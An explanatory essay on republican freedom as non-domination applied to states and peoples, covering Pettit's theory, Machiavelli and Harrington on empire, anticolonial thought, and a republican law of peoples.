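# Freedom as non-domination among states and peoples

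## What is freedom as non-domination, and how can a state lack it?

Freedom as non-domination is a conception of liberty in political philosophy under which people are free when nobody has the power to interfere at will in the choices that matter to them. Such a power makes them unfree even if it is never used. The idea belongs to republicanism, a line of thought that runs from the Roman republic through the cities of Renaissance Italy to the English, American and French revolutions. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, and the historian Quentin Skinner revived it in the 1990s. Since the early 2000s, republican writers have been asking whether a state can lack freedom in the same way, because a stronger state, a company or a lender can interfere at will in its choices.

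The stock example is the slave of a kind master, who gives no unwelcome orders, never whips him and lets him spend the day as he likes. Nobody interferes with this slave, yet the Romans counted him unfree simply because he had a master, as Pettit recalls in the interview *What Is Republicanism?* (geopolitique.eu, 2024). They called his condition *dominatio*. Its opposite was the standing of the *liber*, the citizen whom the law protected from anyone's mastery.

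Jeremy Bentham, the English reformer, took the opposing view in the late eighteenth century. He held that freedom was the absence of interference, however insecure that absence, and that security was a separate good. Most liberals have followed him. Isaiah Berlin later gave the view its best-known image, in which a choice is free when every option is an open door, including the doors the person does not want to go through. The unwanted options matter because, if only obstacles to what someone wants took away freedom, as Thomas Hobbes had held, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison.

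Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, accepts Berlin's correction but adds that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at his own discretion, because people then walk through only with his permission. Berlin's argument against Hobbes was that prisoners can't become free by growing fond of their cells. A similar argument seems to apply to Berlin's own view, since if freedom requires only open doors, a slave could become free by flattering the doorkeeper.

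### Control without interference

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts the definition from a single choice. Someone interferes in a choice by removing an option, penalizing it or misrepresenting it, or by credibly threatening to do one of these things. Someone dominates the choice by having the power to interfere at will, or more or less at will. The traditional word for such power is "arbitrary", which here means only that the power is unchecked, so a master holds arbitrary power even if every order he gives is wise and fair.

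In his essays on international order, Pettit uses a notion of control to explain how a power that nobody uses can still affect what people do. A controls B's choice to the extent that A raises the probability that B will choose as A wishes. Control is "alien" when it reduces B's own say over the choice, and it can take three forms. The first is interference. The second is invigilation, Pettit's word for watching someone's choices and standing ready to interfere only if they displease the watcher. B may always choose what A happens to like and never face interference, but A would have stepped in if B had been inclined to choose otherwise. The third is intimidation, in which B expects interference and adjusts in advance, so A doesn't need to interfere.

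Invigilation and intimidation differ in what each party has to know. A person can live under invigilation without knowing it. Pettit holds that people who learn only afterwards that someone had power over them were unfree all along, provided the one holding the power was aware of it. Intimidation works through the weaker party's beliefs, so a reputation for power can be enough to intimidate them, and Hobbes had already remarked that such a reputation is itself power.

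The probability definition doesn't fit a master who doesn't care what his slave does, a case close to the one the theory started from. Such a master doesn't make any particular choice more likely. In his 2024 essay, Pettit defines control more simply, as the ability to hinder another's choice at will, and divides it into an active form and a standby form. The indifferent master has standby control. This definition seems safer to use from here on, with the three routes explaining how such power reaches the person under it.

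Some kinds of influence do not dominate. If A gives B honest reasons, B's options are unchanged and B can ignore the reasons. Lying is different, because misrepresentation counts as interference. An offer that B can refuse keeps the original option and adds a new one, which is to do the same thing and take the reward. But an offer that B cannot refuse works like a penalty, even if it is pleasant. Interference also does not dominate when B can stop it. Someone who gives a friend their cigarettes to hide, and can get them back by asking, is still in control. Politics depends heavily on this kind of controlled interference, because it allows a state to tax and punish its citizens while leaving them free.

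### Private and public domination

No one could be protected against every power in every choice. Republicans therefore concentrate on the basic liberties, which are choices that everyone in a society can exercise at the same time: speech, association, religion, work, residence, and owning and trading under shared rules. Pettit judges how much protection is enough by an intuitive standard, the eyeball test. People have the standing of free persons if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from the others' power to interfere.

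The words "good reason" make the test depend on a person's protection rather than their temperament, so a timid person with solid legal protection passes and a defiant person without it fails. The test also allows differences in wealth, so long as the neighbour with the private plane has no hold over anyone else. Pettit uses the example of Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Law and custom give her husband Torvald power over her. Even if he were full of goodwill and regretted having that power, she would depend on his goodwill lasting, so her remedy is a change in the law.

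Husbands and employers are sources of private domination. Restraining them takes a strong state, which then becomes a danger itself. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, imagines a benevolent colonial government or despot whose laws protect everyone against everyone else. The inhabitants could look one another in the eye, but they would still suffer public domination, because nothing obliges the government to go on ruling well and it could choose tomorrow to serve some of them very badly.

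To keep a state from dominating its citizens, Pettit asks that it act on terms they jointly impose on it. Over years of argument, citizens settle on common standards, such as equality or free speech, and officials who flout them face opposition and dismissal. The state cannot simply do what each citizen wants, because citizens disagree, and simple majority rule would leave a permanent minority subject to the will of others.

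Pettit pairs this with a second index, the tough-luck test. Suppose the government builds a prison near your home, taxes your line of business, or makes it harder for your relatives abroad to join you. If you share equally in control of the state, you have no reason to see a hostile or indifferent will behind the decision and can put it down to bad luck, as you would a storm. Pettit grants that even the best existing states fall somewhat short. The test is also rather vague. People who lose in politics can nearly always find grounds for suspicion, and they and the winners will disagree about whether those grounds are good.

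The same distinction divided republicans from defenders of British rule in America during Bentham's lifetime. The defenders argued that the colonists had no special complaint, because people in Britain had to obey Westminster's laws too. That is a fair point if freedom is non-interference. According to Pettit in the geopolitique.eu interview, republicans replied that Britons lived under laws their own government had made, while the Americans had a foreign master.

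### From persons to states

The colonists had a foreign government instead of their own. But a people can have its own government, control it well, and still be subject to someone else's power.

Pettit's 2016 essay starts from the claim that a state is a corporate agent. Like a church or a business, it has goals, forms judgments about its circumstances and acts on them. It also speaks for itself when it passes laws, signs treaties and announces policies, and others hold it to its word. Because it speaks through several bodies, such as a parliament, courts and a central bank, it needs procedures for settling conflicts between them. A state can be an agent in this sense without having a national soul. A people, in this usage, is the body of individuals whom a state rules and in whose name it claims to act, whatever their language or ethnicity.

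When those individuals control the state, it acts for them roughly as a lawyer acts for a client. Its laws and treaties are theirs, so the people can also count as an agent, acting through the state.

Outsiders can interfere with a state's options in the same ways that one person can interfere with another's. An army can take an option away. Sanctions can replace the option of annexing a territory with the option of annexing it and incurring a heavy penalty. A powerful state can hint that a weaker one will find it hard to join an important forum. The power to interfere may lie with other states, but also with corporations, armed networks, transnational churches or bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Laborde and Ronzoni argue in *What is a Free State?* that the unchecked power unleashed by globalisation creates new opportunities for such interference.

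Domination of a state matters for individual freedom because citizens lose control of their laws. If an outsider can keep a state from adopting certain laws, and the state has not accepted that constraint as it might by treaty, its citizens no longer control the state alone. The outsider's will then affects their lives through their own legislature, even if the constitution is unchanged. In a line that *Free states for free citizens!?* quotes, Skinner makes living in a free state both necessary and sufficient for living as a free person. Pettit requires the state to answer to its own people as well as to be free from outsiders.

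Pettit says that he sees no disvalue in the domination of a corporate body as such. He objects to its effect on the individuals whom the body represents, and his 2026 paper takes the same view of collective agents in general. The theory therefore does not value sovereignty for its own sake, and a state's claim to non-domination is conditional. If the citizens had no control over their state to begin with, an outsider takes none away from them, and the argument as it stands does not support the state's claim.

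The claim is also limited in scope. A people's protected choices, its "sovereign liberties", do not include invading its neighbours, just as a person's basic liberties do not include injuring others. To judge how much protection those choices need, Pettit offers the "straight-talk test", an international version of the eyeball test.

### A small state that never receives a threat

Lenna and Dorvany are two invented neighbouring countries. Lenna has three million people, a free press and an honest parliament. Its gas comes through Dorvany, which has sixty million people. Dorvany has never threatened Lenna, and its ambassador is friendly. Still, an official in Lenna's foreign ministry checks every bill for how Dorvany might react. One year, a broadcasting bill would license a radio station run by Dorvanian exiles. Lenna's parliament would have a 70 per cent chance of passing it if Dorvany's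 reaction were not a concern. That concern lowers the chance to 20 per cent, and the bill dies in committee without anyone in Dorvany having contacted Lenna about it.

Lenna is free by Bentham's measure, since no one interfered. By Pettit's measure of control, though, Dorvany has shifted the odds by fifty points through intimidation.

Now change the story. A new generation of legislators has forgotten about Dorvany, the desk at the ministry has closed, and parliament drafts what it likes. Dorvany's officials read every bill and would cut off the gas if one displeased them. For ten years none does. The intimidation has gone and Lenna is still under Dorvany's power, this time by invigilation. (Niko Kolodny, a critic of the republican view, objects to counting a power that merely could be used.)

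Dorvany could also get its way on the planned port tax without dominating Lenna. It might send economists to argue honestly that the tax would hurt both countries. It might offer to pay for a railway if Lenna drops the tax, with Lenna free to decline and be no worse off than before. Or Lenna might sign a customs treaty that caps its port taxes, and keep a real right to leave.

The exiles' listeners in Lenna lose a station they wanted. If their fellow citizens had outvoted them, they could have called it tough luck. But another government, which they have no share in controlling, helped make the decision, and they cannot vote it out, sue it or march on its ministries. The bill's failure therefore does not pass the tough-luck test, even though Lenna's own institutions gave every citizen an equal say.

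Cases like this are hard to prove. The committee's minutes record that the sponsors withdrew their bill, and the sponsors may sincerely say that they value good relations. Every sensible government considers how its neighbours will react, so anticipation alone doesn't show domination. Dorvany dominates Lenna if it can cut off the gas over a radio licence, at will and with little loss to itself, but not if Lenna has only a complaint from the ambassador to expect. An intermediate case is one where Dorvany buys less of Lenna's cheese out of annoyance. Whether that withdraws an offer or imposes a penalty depends on what Lenna was entitled to count on.

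## Why did republics that prized freedom also build empires?

The idea that a state can be unfree grew out of the Roman contrast between slaves and free citizens, and many of those who developed it were citizens of states that ruled others. In a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Skinner describes how the historians Sallust, Livy and Tacitus applied this contrast to politics. Tacitus wrote that the whole senatorial class lived in servitude under the emperor Tiberius, because even people of that rank depended on his goodwill and his whims could be lethal.

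Early modern writers applied the contrast to states. In *On the Slogans of Republican Political Theory* (2010), Skinner puts their view in two slogans, that people can be free only in a free state and that a free state depends only on the will of its own citizens. Enroth explains in *On the Uses of Republican Liberty in Global Political Theory* (2012) that, for Skinner's sources, a state could fall into slavery either because another state conquered or colonised it or because its own constitution left its rulers with discretionary powers.

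The English quarrel of the 1640s was about discretionary powers. In an article for the British Academy, Skinner describes critics of Charles I who held that they were slaves as long as they depended on the king's goodwill for their rights. This argument was dangerous for governments. In *Free states and individual liberty* (2014), he points out that republicans reserved the word "freedom" for certain radical forms of representative government, which allowed them to call other governments slavery.

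Both slogans concern a citizen's own state, so someone could fully accept them and still want that state to rule its neighbours, as many people in Renaissance Florence did. In *Machiavelli and Empire*, Hörnqvist traces a Florentine tradition of liberty at home and empire abroad back to the late thirteenth century. Mowl (2018), in *Liberty and Empire in Florentine Renaissance Republicanism*, finds that humanist scholars used concepts from Roman sources to describe Florence's subjection of its neighbours. Sallust had also given them a reason to connect liberty with empire. In his account, Rome grew haltingly under its kings, grew exceptionally fast as a republic, and declined once it lost its liberty.

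### Machiavelli's case for growth

Niccolò Machiavelli served the Florentine republic as a secretary and diplomat until it fell in 1512. His *Discourses*, a commentary on Livy's history of Rome, contain the best-known argument that a free state should be built to expand. He begins with the long quarrel between Rome's senate and its common people, in the chapter *Whether it was possible in Rome to contrive such a government* (Standard Ebooks edition). Sparta had avoided such quarrels by keeping foreigners out and staying small, and Venice by not using its common people in war. Rome armed its commons and let their numbers grow, which made Rome strong but the commons hard to govern. Machiavelli thought Rome could not have had the strength without the unrest.

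Machiavelli then considers how a republic might avoid expanding. He thinks others make war on a republic either to master it or because they fear it will master them. If a founder put a small republic in a naturally strong place, fortified it well, and forbade expansion by law, it would be difficult to conquer and nobody would have reason to fear it. He says that if this balance could last, it would be the true form of political life.

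Machiavelli doesn't believe that a republic can stay small. Human affairs are always changing, so sooner or later necessity will force it to expand, and then a constitution designed for staying small will fail. Sparta subjugated nearly all of Greece and lost everything after Thebes revolted. Venice acquired much of Italy, mostly with money and cunning, and lost it in a single battle. Long peace wouldn't help either, because ease would make the citizens soft and divided. Since he knows of "no middle way", he concludes that a founder should follow Rome and put up with the unrest.

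Machiavelli's examples don't show that a republic must expand. Sparta and Venice failed after they had expanded, which is evidence only that a state designed to stay small makes a poor empire, and he himself says that Sparta lasted a long time. He also neglects his own point about fear. A republic that grows for safety gives each of its neighbours a reason to attack it, or to grow in turn. His advice might work for one free state but can't work for all, since each could follow it only by taking away the independence of others. Expansion therefore can't be among the sovereign liberties.

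Expansion also endangered the expanding state's own freedom. Machiavelli ties Rome's internal quarrels to the measures that made it great, and he concedes that those quarrels eventually overthrew its freedom. According to *Historicizing Liberty and Empire*, the historian David Armitage sees Machiavelli as differing from Sallust in holding that no state can escape the pressure to expand. If Machiavelli is right, a republic must risk its freedom by expanding or lose it to a conqueror.

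### How Rome's allies became its subjects

In *That commonwealths have followed three methods for extending their power*, Machiavelli compares the ways republics had expanded. Athens and Sparta ruled other cities directly. He calls this method useless because holding down cities used to freedom takes a very large army, and a city with only subjects has no partners to supply one. The ancient Etruscans formed a league of twelve cities in which none had authority over the rest, and the Swiss had a similar league in his own time. Rome took partners too, but kept the command and the seat of government for itself.

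His account of Rome's Italian partners is among the most acute descriptions of domination in the republican tradition. The partners lived with Rome as equals in most respects, and their armies joined Rome's in conquering peoples abroad who were used to living under kings. These peoples received Roman governors and recognised only Rome as their master. Without noticing, the partners had "wrought out their own enslavement" with their own blood. They were now surrounded by Roman subjects and faced a city far stronger than the one they had joined. By the time they understood their mistake and rebelled, it was too late, and Rome made them subjects as well.

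In this account, the allies never had to agree to a master. The terms of their partnership may have stayed the same, but each victory they helped to win meant that Rome could do a little more to them if it chose.

The league is the best of Machiavelli's three methods of expansion by the republican measure, because no member is master of the others. Machiavelli ranks it behind Rome's method because he judges the methods by how far they let a state grow. Leagues decide slowly, he says, and stop growing at twelve or fourteen members, since each member gains little from conquests it has to share. But they rarely draw their members into war and can easily keep what they have.

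How much he really preferred Rome is a matter of dispute. On the usual reading, he put empire ahead of freedom when the two collided. Silva (2025), in *Machiavelli against Imperialism*, reads him instead as a critic of Roman expansion who was calling for confederation. The ranking itself counts against Silva, because Machiavelli says in so many words that the Roman method was the true one. Silva's best evidence may be the end of the same chapter, where he tells his fellow Tuscans that if Rome is too hard to imitate they should imitate the Etruscans, who kept their power for a long time in security. (Immanuel Kant later proposed a federation of free states, and Daniel Deudney, a present-day political scientist, looks to the American union for a model of how republics can be secure together.)

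Machiavelli recognized what expansion did to others. In *With what nations the Romans had to contend*, he calls subjection to a republic the hardest of all servitudes because it lasts longer than subjection to a prince and offers less hope of escape. He adds that a republic tries to strengthen itself by weakening everyone else, whereas a prince of ordinary humanity treats his subject cities alike and leaves them most of their old institutions. The Samnites, a people of southern Italy, held out against Rome for forty-six years while they were free. After their defeat, they told Hannibal that they could hardly defend themselves against one legion.

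This claim challenges the view that making states answer to their citizens will by itself make them safe for outsiders. If a republic serves its citizens because they control it, then better control at home may make it a harsher master abroad, at least when the citizens gain from the subjects' weakness. But Machiavelli offers little evidence for the claim. He relies on a few ancient cases and sets aside princes who don't fit, the "eastern despots" who laid countries waste.

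### Harrington and the English republic

England became a republic in 1649, after Parliament's side executed Charles I, and was soon expanding. Armitage (1992), in *The Cromwellian Protectorate and the Languages of Empire*, describes an English book of 1652 whose frontispiece showed the republic as Britannia, with Neptune urging her to gain dominion at sea by conquest as well as inheritance. In April 1654 the council of Oliver Cromwell, who now ruled as Lord Protector, ratified a peace with the Dutch. According to one councillor's notes, it met the next day to discuss what to do with 160 warships that the peace had left without a use. The members considered attacking France or Spain, and chose Spain's American possessions as the richer and weaker target. A general objected that supply and tropical disease would make the plan unworkable. Cromwell replied that he hoped it would pay for itself,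 but the expedition failed. A historian whom Armitage cites doubts the accuracy of the councillor's notes, since the council's order books record no meeting on that day.

James Harrington published *The Commonwealth of Oceana* in 1656, soon after that failure. Oceana is a lightly disguised England, and its provinces, Marpesia and Panopea, stand for Scotland and Ireland. Harrington's main idea is that power follows property. Where ordinary people own the land they plough, they also hold the weapons and will use them to defend what is theirs, so they stay free. He therefore wanted a law to keep land widely spread and a rule that officeholders take turns.

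Harrington took from Machiavelli the division between commonwealths "for preservation", such as Sparta and Venice, and commonwealths "for increase", such as Rome. He thought the difference lay in how many citizens they admitted. A commonwealth for preservation admits only as many as it needs for defence, while one for increase admits enough to grow. A cramped site and a lack of suitable arms confined Venice to preservation, but Oceana could be a commonwealth for increase.

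Harrington argues that power at home should rest with the people who hold the land, but a province is ruled by outsiders, who can keep it only if their own country is strong enough to outweigh it. He states this as a fact about provinces, not as an objection to having them. The empire's purpose would be to spread civil liberty and freedom of conscience, and he calls such a "patronage of the world" the kingdom of Christ. This patronage resembles the kind master's rule on a larger scale.

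Armitage nevertheless reads *Oceana* as a criticism of the English republic's expansion. Republicans had learned from Roman history to expect that conquest would turn a republic into a hereditary monarchy and its citizens into subjects, and Cromwell's friends and enemies were already exchanging rumours that he would take the title of emperor. Armitage's reading plausibly describes what Harrington feared from Cromwell, but it is harder to see Harrington as an opponent of empire in general, given what he says about provinces and patronage. Like Machiavelli, he seems to have worried mainly about what empire would do to the people at its centre.

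### The colonised take up the argument

Parliament's supporters had used the republican argument against the king in the 1640s, and Americans used it against Parliament in the 1760s. Parliament had imposed a stamp tax on the colonies and repealed it in 1766 after protests and boycotts. At the same time, it passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed the power to make laws binding the colonies "in all cases whatsoever". The repeal reduced interference with the colonists, but republicans judged the colonists' freedom by the power Parliament claimed over them.

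Joseph Priestley, the chemist and dissenting minister, argued in a 1769 pamphlet that even a tiny tax would be servitude, because whoever can make the colonists pay one penny can by the same power make them pay their last. The size of the tax therefore reflects only what Parliament wants at the moment. Priestley added that members of Parliament would have every reason to ask for more, since taxing people overseas would ease their own burden.

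Richard Price, another dissenting minister, generalised the point in the tracts on civil liberty he wrote during the American war. People are dependent, in the words Enroth quotes, whenever they are "held under the power of masters", and Price thought this was true of any country subject to another country's legislature in which it had no voice. His argument does not rely on anything specific to Englishmen or Protestants, so it would apply equally to Ireland or Bengal.

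The Americans who benefited from the argument did not apply it so widely. Britain's attempt to restrain westward settlement had been one of their major grievances, and after independence they held slaves and spread across the continent, displacing and killing its native peoples. In Haiti, enslaved people revolted in 1791 and by 1804 had won an independent state without slavery. The slave-trading states around it, from North America to Brazil, could not accept the liberation of slaves and isolated it.

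Engelsberg Ideas' *Conflicting ideas of liberty* reports Skinner's claim that the British came to define freedom as non-interference in response to the American and French revolutions. This definition suited an imperial power, because a colony that its rulers mostly left alone could no longer call itself unfree. Explicit talk of free states also became rarer. Herron (2015), in *State freedom and international relations*, argues that the idea of a free state survived under other names in later disputes between governments over non-intervention, sovereign equality and self-determination.

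In her history of self-determination, *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), the political theorist Adom Getachew argues that African and Caribbean leaders wanted to remake the international order as well as build nations. Historians have often described these leaders, among them Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, Eric Williams of Trinidad and Tobago, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Michael Manley of Jamaica, as nation-builders who wanted for their own countries what Europeans already had. But the leaders saw empire as a worldwide hierarchy that would outlast colonial rule, so a new state would need protection from the power of others as well as formal independence. "Non-domination" is more Getachew's word than theirs, but Nkrumah's term "neo-colonialism" comes very close to it. He used it for the condition of a formally independent state whose policy outsiders direct through its economy.

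Anticolonial leaders began their efforts at the United Nations. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination and called for a speedy end to colonial rule. Their most durable achievement was ending the legal standing of colonial rule. The declaration protected the new states against foreign rule, but protected them little against pressure on their trade or finances.

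Nkrumah and Williams hoped that regional federation would supply some of the strength their states lacked. Both looked to the American example, in which former colonies had united because each was too weak to stay independent alone. The West Indies Federation started in 1958 and collapsed in 1962, after Jamaicans voted to leave. In 1963 African states formed the Organisation of African Unity, an association of sovereign states, instead of the political union Nkrumah had hoped for. In both regions leaders disagreed over how much power to give a federal centre. This is an awkward problem for republicans, because a centre strong enough to protect its members from outsiders may also be strong enough to dominate them.

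In 1974 poorer states won the UN General Assembly's support for a New International Economic Order. They wanted control over their natural resources, better prices for their raw materials and rules for multinational companies. Richer states resisted, and the programme could not compel them. The debt crisis of the 1980s then left many of the programme's supporters dependent on foreign lenders.

### Did empire betray the principle?

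Republics that built empires can be accused of betraying their own ideal, and the charge fits the American founders well. They declared that all men are created equal and objected to a distant power they could not control, then became such a power for others.

This explanation fits Machiavelli much less well. He openly admired the Samnites' love of freedom and just as openly recommended the methods that destroyed it. These positions are consistent if freedom is something each people tries to secure for itself. Harrington could likewise want power to follow property in Oceana but not in its provinces. The better explanation for both is that their concern with freedom extended only to citizens. Price's argument has no such limit, so someone who accepts it cannot defend an empire by pointing to the liberty of the people at its centre.

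A more radical claim, which has some support, is that freedom at home depended on domination abroad. The Dutch republic fought for Spain's colonies partly to weaken a monarchy that threatened it in Europe, and overseas wealth helped to keep it independent. American settlers gained their independent farms by taking other peoples' land. These cases show that conquest sometimes helped to secure citizens' freedom, but they don't show that citizens could not have been free without it. The Swiss, whom Machiavelli used as a living model of a league, are at least a partial counterexample. They kept their freedom without a Roman kind of empire, although they hired out their soldiers for other people's wars.

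Republicans today can reject the case for empire by holding that outsiders' freedom matters as much as citizens' freedom. Machiavelli's argument for expansion lacked this premise and fails once it is added. But his security problem remains, because a free state that gives up expansion still needs another way to protect itself from neighbours who may want to dominate it.

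## What does the republican law of peoples ask of states?

Machiavelli left free states with a security problem. Pettit's answer is an international order that protects every people in the same set of choices, so that no state has to grow to be safe. He first set this out in a 2010 article, *A Republican Law of Peoples*. He restated it in *Domination and Global Political Justice* (2015), edited by Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore, and gave a more compact version in a 2016 essay. The phrase "law of peoples" comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who used it as the title of a 1999 book about how peoples should deal with one another.

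The 2010 article addresses peoples who already have a representative state, meaning an effective state whose people have the means to control what it says and does. They should avoid domination in their relations with each other, with companies and with international bodies, and they should help less fortunate peoples to get representative states too. By 2016 the two tasks had become two halves of one ideal. Everyone should belong to a people that controls its own state, and no outsider should dominate such a state. (Unrepresentative states get no claim of their own, a restriction that *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges.)

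### A world that keeps its states

Pettit assumes that states will persist. He argues that a state has to care about at least some of its members to survive, and that such a state won't dissolve itself because another state would take over its territory. All states could in principle abdicate together, but he thinks that highly unlikely.

This argument is about what is feasible. Pettit says that republican freedom might do better in a stateless world or under a world state, but he doesn't discuss those worlds. The argument explains why no state will give up its power and leave a vacuum, but not why states couldn't transfer powers to a common government, as the American states did in the 1780s. Pettit allows that borders and state powers may change, which seems to leave room for many such transfers.

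Private bodies and international agencies can dominate a people, just as other states can. A transnational church might threaten a country's believers with excommunication unless their government gives way. A multinational company might hint that it will move abroad and leave unemployment behind unless the state cuts its corporation tax. An agency such as the World Bank or the World Trade Organization can withhold recognition or assistance that a state badly needs. Pettit's companion essay, *Legitimate International Institutions*, is about the danger from agencies.

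### The choices that every people could have

The sovereign liberties, like a person's basic liberties, must be choices that all could exercise at the same time. Pettit excludes military aggression from them. He also excludes economic and diplomatic interference with other peoples, except perhaps in retaliation for an earlier offence, as well as one-sided exploitation of common resources such as fish stocks and one-sided contributions to common dangers such as climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. A state is also not at liberty to oppress its own people. Princes claimed far more liberty after the treaties of Westphalia in 1648, when they could do more or less as they wished within their borders.

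Pettit expects a list of the remaining liberties to emerge from long debate and compromise among states, rather than drawing one up himself, and he calls working it out a major task for international political theory. An international order would then help to define these liberties and help peoples to exercise them, with resources as well as protection where they need both.

The joint-exercise test doesn't settle the hard cases by itself. All states can set their own corporate tax rates at once, so this choice appears to pass. But a state with a very low rate draws companies and revenue away from its neighbours, and Pettit says states should guard against the resulting race to cut taxes. Whether a low rate is a liberty or an offence depends on the standard states agree on. The same is true of a ban on exports or a dam across a shared river.

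Basic liberties are easier to define within societies than among peoples. Pettit lets different societies define them differently, so one may regulate markets less than another, but peoples need a single list that applies to all of them. If strong states have most of the influence in the forums that write this list, it will probably suit them, and a weak state could then be free by the official standard while lacking choices that matter a great deal to it.

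### Talking straight

Pettit uses a straight-talk test to judge whether a people has enough protection. Peoples pass if their representatives can speak openly and deal squarely with one another, and if everyone recognises that they can. Representatives may still bargain strategically, but nobody has to adopt the "mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant", and nobody is entitled to talk like a master. Pettit admits that this test is less vivid than the eyeball test.

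But he counts obstacles to straight talk only if someone could remedy them in the long run. Lenna, the invented country whose gas comes through Dorvany, will always be small and have a neighbour many times its size. But it could build a terminal for gas from elsewhere, or press Dorvany for a transit treaty with an independent arbitrator. If Lenna's ambassador softens what she says about the exiles' radio station because of the pipeline, Lenna fails the test. Any caution she would still show after every possible remedy doesn't count against anyone.

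Taken literally, the test can easily give the wrong result. Diplomats choose their words carefully for many reasons, and some small governments speak bluntly because a great power backs them or because they have nothing left to lose. As with the eyeball test, what matters is whether governments have good reason to be cautious. To find that out, an investigator has to ask who could do what to whom, and with what consequences, so the test describes the goal better than it measures progress towards it.

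### Who could protect the weak?

One candidate is a benevolent hegemon, a state strong enough to police the others and decent enough to do it fairly. Pettit rejects this for the same reason he rejects the kind master. Other states would know what the hegemon could do and would adjust their policies to suit it, even if it never acted. A government that gave the hegemon no thought would escape this intimidation, but it would still be under invigilation, because the hegemon could watch what it did and interfere if it disapproved.

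Pettit calls non-domination a "modally demanding" good, meaning that it has to survive changes in other people's attitudes. Peace that depends on a hegemon's goodwill does not meet this standard, because it would end if the goodwill did.

This rules out a benevolent hegemon as the ideal, but it doesn't show that weak states would be worse off with one than without. Suppose a distant great power guarantees Lenna's gas supply against Dorvany. Lenna has exchanged a neighbour that reads all its draft laws for a protector that cares about very few of them, and it might reasonably consider this a gain. Pettit accepts that people may have to settle for approximations to his ideal for the foreseeable future, so he needs a way to compare amounts of domination. The argument against the hegemon doesn't provide one.

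A world state might restrain even the strongest states, but Pettit thinks states will never agree to one. International agencies already exist. States set them up by treaty, fund them and choose who runs them, so in his view states can hold them to account fairly well. But he doubts that the agencies are strong enough to restrain the powerful.

A lawsuit from the 1980s supports that doubt. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, for mining its harbours and backing the Contras, a rebel force fighting its government. When the court ruled that it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part. In June 1986 the judges found that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs, and that it owed reparation. The court was independent enough to rule against a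 superpower, but it could not enforce its ruling. A state that wins in this court can ask the UN Security Council for enforcement, but the United States has a veto there and used it that October. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, but the United States still did not comply. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, on better terms with Washington, dropped the case.

Pettit is left with two remedies that are meant to work together. One is a stock of shared public reasons that every state accepts as relevant whatever its own interests, such as the equality of states or the duty to keep treaties. States that argue in the same forums for long enough have to appeal to such reasons, since appeals to superior strength persuade nobody, and over time some policies become very hard to defend. Conquest is perhaps the clearest example. Governments once openly claimed territory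 by right of conquest, but those that seize it now usually offer a legal pretext. Even in the Nicaragua case, the United States claimed to be helping El Salvador defend itself.

The other remedy is for weaker states to combine. Pettit thinks they can't simply rely on fully international bodies, because stronger states may have undue influence there. Suppose that Lenna buys 3 per cent of Dorvany's exports. Dorvany can cut off Lenna's gas over a radio licence and hardly notice if Lenna stops buying in return. Now suppose that Lenna and six other small neighbours together buy 30 per cent, and have agreed that a cut-off against one will close all seven markets. Dorvany would now lose ten times as much in exports by punishing Lenna, provided that the other six keep their word. The ability to interfere at will and with little loss to oneself is central to Pettit's definition of domination, and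 Dorvany no longer has it, though it can still interfere.

### Goals and constraints

Pettit gives states and their organisations two sets of goals. Any world of equally free peoples would need the first set, in which states:

- agree on the sovereign liberties and on the global goods that limit them, and back them with an effective system of international law;
- guard against criminal and terrorist networks, and against multinational companies that get states to compete in lowering taxes and relaxing workplace and environmental rules;
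- act together on matters such as sustainable development, public health, a non-dominating commercial order and free-riding.

The second set is remedial, for a world as imperfect as this one. States should:

- supply people whose own state can't protect them from famine or disease, in a way that gets that state back to par and doesn't leave it dependent;
- protect people from oppression by their own state when the collateral costs allow, again with the aim of restoring the state to proper working order;
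- provide for refugees from countries where these evils have made a normal life more or less impossible.

Smaller groups of states can do some of this without worldwide bodies. Mineral-rich countries, for instance, could agree on environmental rules for the mining companies they would otherwise compete to attract.

Pettit also constrains how states may pursue the goals. International organisations must keep to objectives and procedures that fit standards all their members can recognise, or they may dominate those members. Intervention needs support from standards already current, such as widely established human rights, not just from somebody's ideal set of rights, so a people can have good grounds for revolution before outsiders have good grounds for intervening. This requirement also rules out the kind of empire Harrington had in mind, in which one state spreads liberty on its own judgment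 of what liberty requires.

The remaining constraint is that states must give aid and relief multilaterally, because a single benefactor might make the people it helps dependent on its goodwill, and so dominate them. The rule is unusual because it restricts states that are trying to do good. In a famine, the one state with ships nearby may be the only one that can help in time, and it would be perverse to make it wait for partners. Even when aid is multilateral, if one donor pays four-fifths of the relief fund, the recipient depends on that donor almost as much as it would on a sole benefactor. Pettit's reason for the rule suggests a stricter version, in which no single donor could wreck the programme by pulling out.

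### Between Rawls and the cosmopolitans

Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* addresses many of the same questions. He imagines representatives who choose principles for the world without knowing how large or strong their own people is. Their eight principles include keeping treaties, not intervening in one another's affairs, fighting only in self-defence, honouring human rights and assisting peoples whose conditions prevent them from having a decent political order. Rawls and Pettit both make peoples the main parties, and both want assistance to end once a society can run its own affairs.

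Rawls and Pettit differ over power that nobody uses. Rawls's principles mostly concern what peoples do to each other, though he also wants peoples to correct unfair effects of their cooperation. A great power that kept its treaties and never intervened would break none of these principles, even if its neighbours watched carefully for signs of its displeasure. Pettit would still see that great power as a problem. Since its conduct was already blameless, the remedy would have to change what it could do, for example by giving it more to lose from interfering.

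Cosmopolitans such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge also criticised Rawls for limiting his principles of fair distribution to a single society. They wanted those principles to apply to all individuals in the world. Buckinx and colleagues explain why someone concerned with domination might not begin with distribution. A dominating power could give everyone a just share out of benevolence, as a master might give his slave plenty, but the recipients would still have no say. Buckinx and colleagues therefore separate the distribution of goods from global political justice, which concerns how institutions make decisions and who has the standing to make them.

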